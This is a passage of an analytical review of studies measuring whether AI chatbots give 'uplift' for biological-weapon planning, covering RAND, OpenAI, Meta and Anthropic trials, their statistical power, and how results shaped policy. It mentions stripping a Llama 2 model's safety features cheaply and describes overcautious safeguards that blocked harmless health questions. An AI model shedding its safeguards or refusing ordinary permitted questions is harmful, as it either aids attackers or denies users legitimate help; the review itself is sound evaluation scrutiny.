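Both results could also be correct. A chatbot might help a biologist answer a specific question without improving a team's overall plan, because the plan depends on judgement or on other steps where the team is weak. Comparing the two experiments cannot test this explanation, because they differ in so many other ways.

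Two null results do not establish "no effect", although the LessWrong title suggests they do. Crudely pooling RAND's estimate with the smallest expert gain that fits the footnote, weighted by precision, gives a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.8. This is only an illustration, because the studies were so different, and it leaves out the students. But it shows that adding OpenAI's result to RAND's moves the estimate away from zero. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Gryphon Scientific worked on both. Peppin and colleagues noted its involvement in most of the experiments they reviewed.

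Later researchers have had trouble distinguishing the two studies. Peppin and colleagues gave both the same entry in their table, "no statistically significant uplift". This is accurate and avoids treating a difference in wording as a conflict, but it omits that the estimates pointed in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues described RAND's experiment, then presented the paper by Mouton and colleagues, which reports the same experiment, as a separate study of whether GPT-4 gave uplift. RAND never named its models, and the second description seems to combine RAND's authors with OpenAI's chatbot. A reader would therefore count three null results where there were two.

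### Walsh's assessment

In March 2024, Walsh reviewed the two studies together in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that both had concluded that a chatbot gave users no edge in developing plans to misuse biology, and he considered OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift" similar to RAND's conclusion. His summary is fair to the significance tests but less fair to OpenAI's discussion section, where OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 might help experts find information. OpenAI's participants also did not develop plans.

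Walsh thought both summaries might be overstatements, because RAND had tested planning but its summary referred to attacks, and OpenAI had tested access to information but its summary referred to the creation of threats. He was right about both, but narrowing the scope would have fixed only part of OpenAI's sentence. "At most a mild uplift in access to information" would still state an upper limit that a study with 25 people per group could not establish.

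Walsh also doubted that OpenAI's result would generalise, because the experiment "used just one threat scenario". But according to OpenAI's text, the five tasks deliberately involved different agents and processes. Walsh added that using one scenario made it practical for one or two people to evaluate 100 responses, but the experiment produced about 500.

Perhaps he meant that all the participants received the same fixed set of questions, covering the stages of a single process from idea to release. If so, his concern is still reasonable, because five questions are a small sample of what an attacker might need to know, and GPT-4 may be unusually good or bad at those five.

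Walsh considered RAND's results more generalisable because its teams had four scenarios and could choose their own approach. RAND's design did cover a wider range of attacks, but it had only three main plans for each scenario, one of them without a chatbot, so it could not show whether a chatbot's effect varied between scenarios. Walsh criticised RAND for not naming its models, which prevents anyone from checking whether a particular kind of chatbot is more useful to attackers. OpenAI identified the version of GPT-4 it used.

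His most useful suggestion was to look at why people failed. Both studies reduced long written answers to a few numbers, and two plans with the same low score may have different faults. If researchers compared the content systematically, they could find out which steps people get wrong and whether a chatbot helps with those steps. They might learn more from this than from another comparison of averages, especially in studies too small to detect a moderate effect.

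Walsh also pointed out that the question is hard to settle in practice, because people may suspect a conflict of interest when an AI company pays for a study of its own product, but independent researchers may be unable to get the models they most need to test. RAND had no safeguard-free version of the chatbots it tested, while OpenAI could build one for its experiment. The difference in safeguards that makes the two results so hard to compare was therefore partly due to who ran each study.

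## What "no uplift" and "mild uplift" implied for policy

Governments and AI companies were already writing rules about AI and biological weapons when RAND and OpenAI published their studies. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Mouton and colleagues described it as requiring companies to test whether people could use their most advanced models to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the federal government. The order covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and it set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

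Companies were also making rules for themselves. OpenAI had recently published its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. In both, the company commits to stronger safeguards once its models reach a certain level of dangerous capability.

The most heated argument was about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Some developers, such as Meta, publish them. Anyone can download published weights, run the model privately and retrain it, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Some researchers wanted developers to withhold the weights of very capable models, partly because they feared biological attacks. Others thought withholding weights would give up large benefits to guard against a danger that nobody had demonstrated.

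### The argument from each phrase

"No uplift" supports a case against new restrictions, with these premises:

- Current models help attackers no more than the internet does.
- Governments should restrict a technology because of a danger only if there is evidence that it adds to the danger.
- Models with open weights are no more useful to attackers than the models that researchers tested.

If all of this is true, rules aimed at biological misuse lack supporting evidence, and publishing a model's weights gives attackers nothing they couldn't already find online.

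"Mild uplift" supports a case for monitoring and thresholds:

- A current model already helps people slightly with research for an attack.
- Later models will help more.
- Better research makes a successful attack more likely.
- Some precautions work only if they are in place before a dangerous model comes out.

It follows that someone should measure each new generation of models and decide in advance how much help would call for stronger safeguards.

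The RAND study did not establish "no uplift", since its scores are compatible with a gain of up to 0.8 points. Nor did the OpenAI study establish "mild uplift", since its gains were not statistically significant after correction. OpenAI's data do lean towards some help for experts, so "mild uplift" is slightly better supported as a description of GPT-4 than "no uplift" is as a description of models in general.

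The studies provide no evidence of a trend, because RAND tested two chatbots from the same summer and OpenAI tested only GPT-4. The expectation that later models would help more came from the general pace of progress. OpenAI wrote only that it "seems possible" that future systems could give malicious actors sizable benefits. The expectation was correct at least on tests of knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, AI systems now match or exceed experts on many benchmarks relevant to biological weapons.

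Whether better research makes an attack more likely is a separate question, and neither experiment went beyond written work.

The researchers' recommendations were much more alike than the phrases "no uplift" and "mild uplift." Mouton and colleagues called it "prudent to monitor" future models, wanted regular testing, and offered their method as a contribution to the kind of assessment the executive order required. OpenAI also asked for more and better evaluations. A null result is a weak argument against requiring tests, since one test of two models reveals little about the next model, but it is a stronger argument against restricting what people may release.

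### Models without safeguards

RAND's result is especially weak support for the claim about open weights, because RAND didn't test any models without safeguards or with extra training for the task. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, reported on open weights in 2024 under the executive order. The report's *Public Safety* chapter cites research in which removing the safety features of one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200. Someone with an open model can therefore avoid the refusals that sent RAND's model A users back to search engines.

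The experts in OpenAI's study used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so their situation was closer to that of someone with a capable open model. They gained 0.88 points in accuracy. This is weak evidence that a model without safeguards helps experts, and it does not support the claim that open release adds nothing.

A developer about to publish an open model in January 2024 could fairly have replied that OpenAI's experiment overstated what the new model would add. GPT-4's weights were not public, and the open models of the time were less capable. Mouton and colleagues also thought that models without guardrails might be weaker. But this argument soon stopped applying, because open models caught up with the GPT-4 of 2023, and it never covered open models retrained on biological data.

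### How far a null result should move an opinion

A null result should usually lower a person's estimate of the danger, and Bayes' theorem shows by how much. Suppose someone thinks chatbots are equally likely to add one point to a plan's viability score or to add nothing. RAND's study had about an even chance of missing a one-point gain.

Suppose half of 200 such studies test chatbots that add a point and half test chatbots that add nothing. Of the first 100 studies, 50 report a null result. Of the second 100, 95 do, because the usual threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time. So 50 of the 145 null results come from studies of chatbots that help. Someone who initially thought a one-point gain was 50% likely, and who hears only that the difference was not significant, should therefore still think it about 34% likely.

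After a null result, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by (1 − power) ÷ 0.95. The table gives the resulting probability of a one-point gain.

| Study's power to detect the gain | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 6% | 34% | 83% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | under 1% | 5% | 32% |

Given the RAND study's statistical power, a null result lowers a sceptic's probability of uplift from 10% to 6% and a worried person's from 90% to 83%. Both have updated correctly, but they disagree almost as much as before. The result is even less informative about smaller gains. The study had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true gain of half a point, so a null result lowers a 50% probability of that gain to about 47%.

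These figures are for someone who knows only that the result was not significant. RAND also published its scores, which are more informative because the estimated effect was slightly negative. If the scores follow a bell curve, they are about 17 times as likely with no effect as with a one-point gain. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely would now put the chance of a one-point gain at about 6%, which is much more reassuring than one in three. For a half-point gain, the ratio is only about 3, and the chance falls from 50% to 25%.

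Those calculations treat the two chatbots as interchangeable, which they may not have been. Model A's cells scored slightly higher than the internet-only cells, and for that model alone the chance of a one-point gain falls only from 50% to about 30%. This matters because an attacker who can choose between chatbots needs only one that helps. RAND's evidence against a large average gain is therefore stronger than "no significant difference" suggests, but its evidence about small gains and about the better model is too weak to support "no effect."

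The same method shows how much OpenAI's correction for multiple tests mattered. At the corrected threshold, a test on one task had about an 8% chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation, so a null result would lower a 50% estimate that such a gain exists only to 48%. A single uncorrected test of total accuracy had a 54% chance, and OpenAI's footnote implies that this test would have been significant. That result would raise the estimate from 50% to about 92%, which is too high because OpenAI had not named total accuracy as its main measure in advance. Still, a policymaker who read only "not statistically significant" would have lowered their estimate slightly when the data were a reason to raise it.

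The probability needed to justify a rule depends on the size of the harm. A later forum essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, considers models that can significantly help amateurs. It estimates that releasing their weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The essay puts that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million. Since 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, reaching 100,000 requires an added chance of about 0.33% or a deadlier pandemic.

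The author calls the estimate "quite uncertain", and it applies only to models far more helpful than either study found models to be. But if it is roughly right, even a 6% chance that a model belongs in that class means 6,000 expected deaths a year. Someone can therefore accept RAND's result in full and still favour strict rules. The method's weakness is that a large enough imagined harm can justify almost any restriction, unless the probability comes from evidence and the calculation includes the benefits of release.

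### Who has to prove what

The sceptics had made their case before either study came out. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the anonymous blogger 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a prominent policy paper about open-sourcing highly capable models. AI researchers shared the essay on social media, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

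1a3orn asked for evidence on two points. One was that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. The other was that lack of information is what stops attackers. If other obstacles make up 99.9% of the difficulty, a perfect chatbot removes only the remaining 0.1%. (This is a little too simple, since removing one of several necessary steps can raise the chance of success a lot in relative terms, but the chance may stay tiny.)

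The citations were poor by this standard. Some led to statements from Anthropic based on data that outsiders could not see. Others led to an experiment in which students questioned chatbots about pandemics, with no comparison group using only the internet. A study is evidence of a danger only if it could also have found no danger. 1a3orn's most important complaint was that nothing in the chain of research, apart from Anthropic's unseen data, could have led anyone to conclude that open models were safe.

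Commenters made two good replies. One was that the policy paper had not called for a ban on existing models. It said in a footnote that it did not claim they were already too risky, and it asked developers to assess each new model and be willing to hold it back. A study of 2023 chatbots, with or without a comparison group, could not refute that position. The other reply came from a supporter of open source, who thought "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was a losing argument in the long run because AI was becoming useful for most things. They thought the better question was whether AI helped with weapons more than with everything else, since nobody would ban paper for being useful in a weapons laboratory.

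RAND's experiment, published less than three months later, included the missing comparison group. It could have found that chatbots helped, and it didn't, which supports the sceptics. But by 1a3orn's principle, its null result is poor evidence against a half-point gain, because a study with a one-in-six chance of detecting such a gain would usually find nothing whether or not the gain was real.

Peppin and colleagues made a more academic version of the sceptical case at the end of 2024. The thirteen co-authors include university researchers and staff of Cohere and Mistral, two companies that have released model weights. They open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and judge that popular concerns about AI and biological risk lack scientific support. They want policymakers to consider every step from harmful intent to the release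 of a biological agent, and to concentrate on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. They also warn against mandating assessments that lack rigour.

That last recommendation amounts to a serious objection to rules like those in the executive order. A compulsory test that can't detect a moderate effect costs money and produces null results that companies can quote as reassurance. Peppin and colleagues also doubted the order's use of computing power as a threshold, since small models sometimes match large ones, and a developer could easily manipulate the share of biological data that determines whether a model counts as a "biological model".

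Sagan's maxim is less helpful because it depends on which claim counts as extraordinary. It would be extraordinary if a chatbot enabled an amateur to cause a pandemic, but not if a program that helps with many kinds of research also helped somewhat with this kind. The studies tested something much closer to the second claim, so demanding extraordinary evidence from them is asking too much. Peppin and colleagues were careful to say that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible", and they described it as a future risk, not an immediate threat.

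People on the other side worry more about false reassurance. In January 2024, OpenAI argued that a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It later rejected a "wait and see" policy, in which safeguards are added only after something has gone wrong, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

Brent and McKelvey make the strongest claim of this kind. They state in their title that AI models "Increase Biological Weapons Risk", which contradicts the title of RAND's 2024 press release. They argue that flawed safety assessments may create "a false sense of security" and so make an attack more likely.

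They mainly dispute the belief that attackers need tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people struggle to put into words. As a counterexample, they describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three 2024 models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task relevant to viral weapons.

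If tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than the sceptics think, information matters more, and so does any help a chatbot gives in finding it. The 2011 attack in Norway suggests that a determined person can learn a difficult procedure from written sources. But the attacker did so without a modern chatbot, which is a reason to doubt that one would have added much. A single success also doesn't show how many people tried and failed, and making explosives is a different skill from growing viruses.

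The conversations show what the models could explain, and Brent and McKelvey may well be right that this is dangerous. But claiming an "increase" requires a comparison, and their study, like the research that 1a3orn criticised, had no internet-only group.

Better experiments would help both sides, but they are hard to run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study AI assistance with weapons may break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often use harmless substitute tasks instead, and much of the relevant data is classified. Governments that wait for direct proof that a model helps people build a biological weapon may not get it until there is an attack, but if they accept any plausible story in place of proof, no result could ever count against a restriction.

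The burden of proof should depend on how easily a developer can undo a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards when new evidence appears, so releasing it with monitoring after an inconclusive study is tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, although monitoring can still inform decisions about later models. That developer should therefore have to show more before release, including a test without safeguards that has enough statistical power to detect a meaningful gain. This standard would still have allowed the release of many open models in 2024, because they were clearly weaker than models already available. For the strongest ones, it would have required better evidence than RAND's null result.

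### What official reports made of the results

NTIA made a much stronger claim than its sources supported. Its chapter on public safety stated that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" over information on the internet. That sentence covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and every model available in mid-2024. RAND had tested only two chatbots from summer 2023, and only on biological attack plans, and even its short summary kept the qualifier "measurably".

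The footnote to NTIA's sentence gives AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a "counterpoint", a possible exception to the claim that models offer no uplift. It does not cite RAND or any other uplift study.

NTIA also cites RAND for more cautious statements in the same chapter. A few paragraphs earlier, it wrote that the comparison between what open models provide and what people can find through closed models or search engines "remains unclear". A little later, it noted that earlier evaluations may not cover all the available open models. Both statements use RAND's report fairly, and the first contradicts the claim that no current model offers uplift. The chapter's notes do not cite OpenAI's experiment, which, unlike RAND's, used a model without refusals.

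The agency's recommendations were more balanced than that sentence. NTIA advised the government to let developers keep publishing weights for the time being, monitor the risks, and keep the option of imposing restrictions later. This combines the practical conclusions of "no uplift" and "mild uplift", which were to avoid restrictions now and to keep measuring. NTIA could have defended this position by writing that the evidence of uplift was weak and that openness had clear benefits, without claiming that uplift was absent. However, NTIA acknowledges in the same chapter that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights, so monitoring now and restricting later is riskier for open models than it sounds.

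The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more accurate. It describes earlier uplift studies as finding "no or small, generally statistically insignificant effects", then notes that they had small samples, possibly unrepresentative participants, and models that soon became outdated. It does not name the studies in the text, but the description fits RAND's and OpenAI's, and "no or small" combines their two phrases.

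The phrase "no or small" is still flawed, because it describes the size of the effects when the studies were too small to rule out fairly large ones. "Too imprecise to show whether there was an effect" would have been better. But the limits are stated right beside the finding, where a minister or an adviser in a hurry would see them.

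## How AI companies have described their own uplift tests since 2024

In 2024, AI companies usually presented a null result as a reason to release a model. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were adding safeguards to their strongest models without first proving that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The models had improved a great deal, but the companies had also begun to ask whether they could rule out a danger. A null result from a small study is much less reassuring by that standard.

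### Meta's "no significant uplift"

Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes an experiment that resembled RAND's. Pairs of people, some with relevant training and some without, spent six hours planning an imaginary chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with search tools and a library of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans and used a Delphi process to settle their differences.

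Meta reported "no significant uplift" and judged that releasing the models carried a low risk. It did not give the number of teams, the scores, a p-value or a confidence interval. It mentioned a power analysis showing that the sample was big enough, but did not say how large an effect the sample could detect. Readers therefore can't tell whether Meta had excluded a moderate gain or only a very large one.

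Meta added that the result held separately for each model size and for chemical and biological scenarios. These subgroup results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because each subgroup has fewer teams than the whole study, which makes a null result more likely even if the model helps.

In its April 2025 model card for Llama 4, Meta mentions expert-designed tests of whether the model could help with chemical or biological attacks, but gives no results.

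### From "some uplift" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic's March 2025 post *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* described small experiments in which employees and outside participants did written tasks about acquiring a biological weapon and planning its use. Anthropic wrote that its latest model gave novices "some amount of uplift", and that groups with Claude "seemed to outperform" those with only the internet. It didn't give group sizes or report whether any difference was significant. Meta, by contrast, had reported the outcome of a significance test but not the estimated difference.

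Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps, because even the best plan from someone with access to the model contained critical mistakes. This is a different standard from uplift, since a plan can be far better than anything the internet-only group produced and still fail.

Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. In one of the trials behind the decision, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft an acquisition plan. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5.

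Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, although it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, wrote that models in this category "meet more dangerous capability thresholds", which presents a failure to rule out a crossing as a finding that one occurred.

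### Why a null result stops being reassuring

In an ordinary significance test, researchers start by assuming that the model makes no difference, and they need strong data to reject that assumption. If the study is too small, they can't reject it, and the company releases the model as planned. In a rule-out test, researchers start by assuming that the model is dangerously helpful, so the company adds safeguards if the study is too small to show otherwise.

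The hypothetical study of forty volunteers would therefore lead to release under the first test and to safeguards under the second, because its interval includes both zero and the one-point gain that would matter. The result of a rule-out test also depends on the threshold. For example, RAND's twelve scores would rule out an average gain of one point but not one of half a point.

This change also gives companies a reason to pay for more participants. A company that wants to release its model does best with a small, noisy experiment if a null result is enough for release, but such an experiment works against it if it has to rule out a dangerous effect. This is probably the best argument for the new standard, but it only works if the company looks at the whole confidence interval and not just the average.

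### OpenAI's forecast of June 2025

OpenAI went further and acted on a prediction that its forthcoming models would reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (June 2025). Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of its o3 model to reach that level. The main concern was "novice uplift", meaning that people without a background in biology could do dangerous things. Heidecke was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understood than about new ones.

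The forecast did not come with a new comparison between people with and without a model. OpenAI justified acting anyway by rejecting a "wait and see" approach to safeguards. Heidecke told Axios that catching 99% of harmful uses would not be good enough, and that "near perfection" was necessary. Meeting that standard requires starting work before the dangerous model exists.

OpenAI applied this reasoning the next month when it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. It treated the system as High in biology to be cautious, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had also lacked conclusive evidence in January 2024, when it wrote of "at most a mild uplift".

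Fortune wrote that OpenAI, in its June forecast, expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier". That is wrong, because the forecast was for High, and OpenAI's framework has a level above that called Critical.

### A ratio of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, divides most evaluations into "rule-out" evaluations, which can show that a model falls below a level of concern, and "rule-in" evaluations, which can show that it has reached one. If a model does too well on a rule-out evaluation, the test can no longer show that the model is below the level of concern, but the result doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

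One trial concerned ASL-4, the next level up, which covers substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, using the internet either alone or with a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders gave each protocol an overall score and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained. The internet-only scores and the differences below are calculated from the averages and ratios that Anthropic reported.

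| Model | Average score with the model | Internet only | Difference | Ratio | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, but the difference in scores between the groups rose by nearly half. The internet-only group in the later trial had four days instead of two and scored higher, which held the ratio down. Anthropic explained this and sensibly compared each model with its own control group. Still, a reader who saw only the two ratios would underestimate how much the protocols had improved.

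Anthropic decided in advance that an uplift of more than 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal of increasing capability. Opus 4.5 reached neither threshold, and the company reported that the model "continued to perform below the rule-out threshold" in the trial.

The ratio fell just short of the threshold of 2. The Opus 4.5 group had ten people and its control group had eleven, and the ratio would have reached 2 if one person in the Opus 4.5 group had scored 0.10 higher. Anthropic gave no confidence interval with the result. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. With that interval, the trial would be good evidence that Opus 4.5 helped, but it could not rule out an uplift of more than 2.

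Anthropic compared an average with a threshold, which isn't enough to rule anything out. If a model's true uplift is exactly 2, its measured uplift will fall below 2 about half the time, whatever the size of the trial. A rule-out threshold used this way gives the company no reason to run a larger trial.

The company was probably still right not to apply ASL-4 safeguards, but the critical failures in the protocols support that decision much better than the ratio of 1.97 does. The company said a single critical failure would likely make a protocol unworkable, and the average protocol had almost six. It also used several other tests and warned that written protocols may be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

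### The Mythos Preview trial

Anthropic ran a similar trial in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it did not release to the public. Twelve biologists used the model without safeguards, ten used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. All had up to 16 working hours.

Participants who used Mythos Preview wrote "significantly better protocols than the internet-only control group", according to the system card. Anthropic reports no p-value or confidence interval and names no statistical test. It also uses "significantly" in its everyday sense elsewhere in the card, so it isn't clear that this is a statistical claim. With groups of twelve and six, a two-sided test has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 1.5 standard deviations or larger. If the result is statistically significant, the estimate may well be too high,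 because only unusually large differences reach significance in such a small trial.

Anthropic put the average scores in a chart, and later accounts give different numbers from it. One later review gives 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for a control group, which would make the ratio 2.4. The chart also covers the Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group, so the two control scores may come from different bars. The earlier threshold of 2 lies between the two ratios, so a misread bar could change whether the result appears to exceed it, and companies should print such numbers in the text.

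The count of critical failures is clearer, averaging 4.3 in protocols written with Mythos Preview and 6.6 in those written with Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Five protocols the model wrote alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists working with it did no better on this measure.

The trial's average of 4.3 was below the threshold of 4.5 that Anthropic had called an important signal a few months earlier. But Anthropic now considered a result notable only if the average was below 1.8, and its account of the trial does not mention that the model had met the earlier threshold.

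There are fair reasons for the change. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might update the threshold, and it now used the trial to study help with known weapons, not the more advanced capabilities that ASL-4 covered. It already planned to apply safeguards against help with known weapons, so the new threshold did not reduce protection. However, a reader comparing the cards would have expected Anthropic to point out that the model had crossed a threshold the company had set in advance.

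### "Treated as" dangerous

The Mythos Preview card was the first that Anthropic published under the new version of its policy, adopted in February 2026. Under this version, the company would put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on an overall judgement of risk. It also began to distinguish two thresholds. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

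Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether a model had passed the first threshold, and applied safeguards anyway. *Section 2* summarised this as "Threshold Likely Crossed", which may be true but goes beyond what Anthropic had said.

A company's summary can also be firmer than the evidence behind it. In September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. The executive summary states that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed section, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having these capabilities. After the automated tests, it concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold. The executive summary therefore presented a precautionary judgment as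 a finding that the model was dangerous. RAND's summaries in 2024 had instead made uncertain results sound reassuring.

Anthropic has become less certain in its judgements about the second threshold, CB-2. In June 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Three months later, it decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, because the model had weak original ideas and poor judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

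The September decision relied on expert opinion and automated tests, and the card reports no new comparison with an internet-only group. Anthropic said it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping them makes sense for a company that has already decided to apply safeguards, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about how much the models help.

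The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. These ratings are useful, but they are experts' impressions of help, and RAND's debriefs had shown that impressions can match scores poorly.

In another exercise, five teams worked with the model on a defensive problem in plant disease. Two teams included specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. Anthropic agreed with its partner that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap" in this scenario.

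That conclusion treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that the difference is small, a common mistake with null results that in this case makes the model look more dangerous. With two specialist teams and three generalist teams, both specialist teams would outscore every generalist team by chance one time in ten, so the exercise was too small for a test based on rankings to reach significance. The best evidence for Anthropic's interpretation comes from only one generalist team, which outscored a specialist team on every measure.

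OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that the company is "treating" all three models in the family as High in biological and chemical risk, which describes what the company will do. It also states that none of the models "reach" the High threshold for the ability to improve AI itself, a wording that describes what a model can do. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life sciences model, OpenAI wrote more directly that its biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High".

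In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, Mowshowitz complained that Google had given only a brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests and withheld many results. He thought Anthropic had published far more, though it had sometimes done the same.

By November 2026, Anthropic was publicly describing its newest models in terms of access and safeguards, without relying on a figure for uplift. The product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the model is so capable in biology and cybersecurity that it "could be used both for good and for harm", and that only vetted organisations can use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same model with strong biology safeguards, which let the company offer it to everyone.

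### Whether anyone can rule out the risk

One objection to the phrase "cannot rule out" is that a company could keep using it about any model, because nobody can prove that a chatbot will never help an attacker.

This would be true if the rule required a company to exclude any help at all, but it is not true if the rule names an amount of help that matters. Anthropic said it had ruled out the ASL-3 threshold for every model before Opus 4. The size of the trial needed depends on how close the model is to the threshold. The figures below assume an uplift threshold of 2, an average score of 0.34 in the internet-only group, and a standard deviation of 0.15 in scores.

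| True uplift | People needed in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no help) | fewer than 10 |
| 1.5 | about 25 |
| 1.8 | about 150 |
| 1.97 | about 6,700 |

A modest trial can show that a model's uplift is below the threshold of 2 if the model gives little help, but no realistic trial can show this for a model just under the threshold. This is acceptable because a model with an uplift of 1.97 is hardly safer than one with an uplift of 2, and a company should probably treat them alike.

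In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* discussed a study in a real laboratory. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues evidence about AI, quotes a passage from it that reads "We did not observe any evidence of uplift in this study". Anthropic added that everyone, including the internet-only group, had done surprisingly well. The wording is careful for a null result, but if people without a model already succeed, a model has little room to improve their scores. Adding participants would not fix that, and ruling out help with harder work would require a harder task.

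Precaution also risks becoming permanent. Anthropic reasoned that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than models it had already treated as crossing CB-1, so it should treat this one the same way. The argument is reasonable, but it lets one inconclusive result decide the status of every later model without a new trial. A company that applies the standard should specify what evidence would persuade it to relax its precautions.

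Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that made Claude Fable 5 hand about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions. The unnecessary precautions had been interrupting people who posed no threat, but the company could correct that within months, which it could not have done with a pandemic.

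### Who sets the threshold

The companies choose the task, the threshold and the words that describe the result. Anthropic's change from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 is one example, and its definition of CB-2 is another. In the Mythos Preview card, CB-2 covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already applied to many models because they make people more productive, and said it would probably revise the policy to match what it had meant. By September, the definition required a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

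The new definition is clearer, and a threshold that every useful model crosses doesn't help with decisions. But the new threshold is also harder to reach, and Anthropic introduced it as its models were approaching the old one. In June, the company had said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which sounds close to the earlier wording. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the definition to fix poor wording or to keep its models from crossing the threshold.

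Some of Anthropic's choices made the standard stricter. It measures uplift against the tools people had in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. If it compared each model with the one before, each increase might look small even as the total uplift kept growing. It also ran its trials on versions without safeguards, which RAND could not do. It kept restrictions on Mythos 5.1 beyond those for CB-1, even though it had decided the model did not cross CB-2.

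A company has reasons both to understate and to overstate uplift. It may report little uplift because safeguards annoy customers and cost money. But warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and a company that stresses danger may hope for rules that burden its competitors. So readers can't correct for bias just by assuming that the true uplift is higher or lower than the company reports.

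Outside readers could check companies' claims if the companies published the group sizes, scores, intervals and thresholds together, kept the same thresholds from one model to the next, and explained any change beside the result it affects. Anthropic published most of this for the Opus 4.5 trial, including a threshold set in advance and the ratio that almost reached it. Meta published none of these numbers for Llama 3, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the result it reported as "no significant uplift" was to being significant.

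## The 2026 laboratory trial with novices

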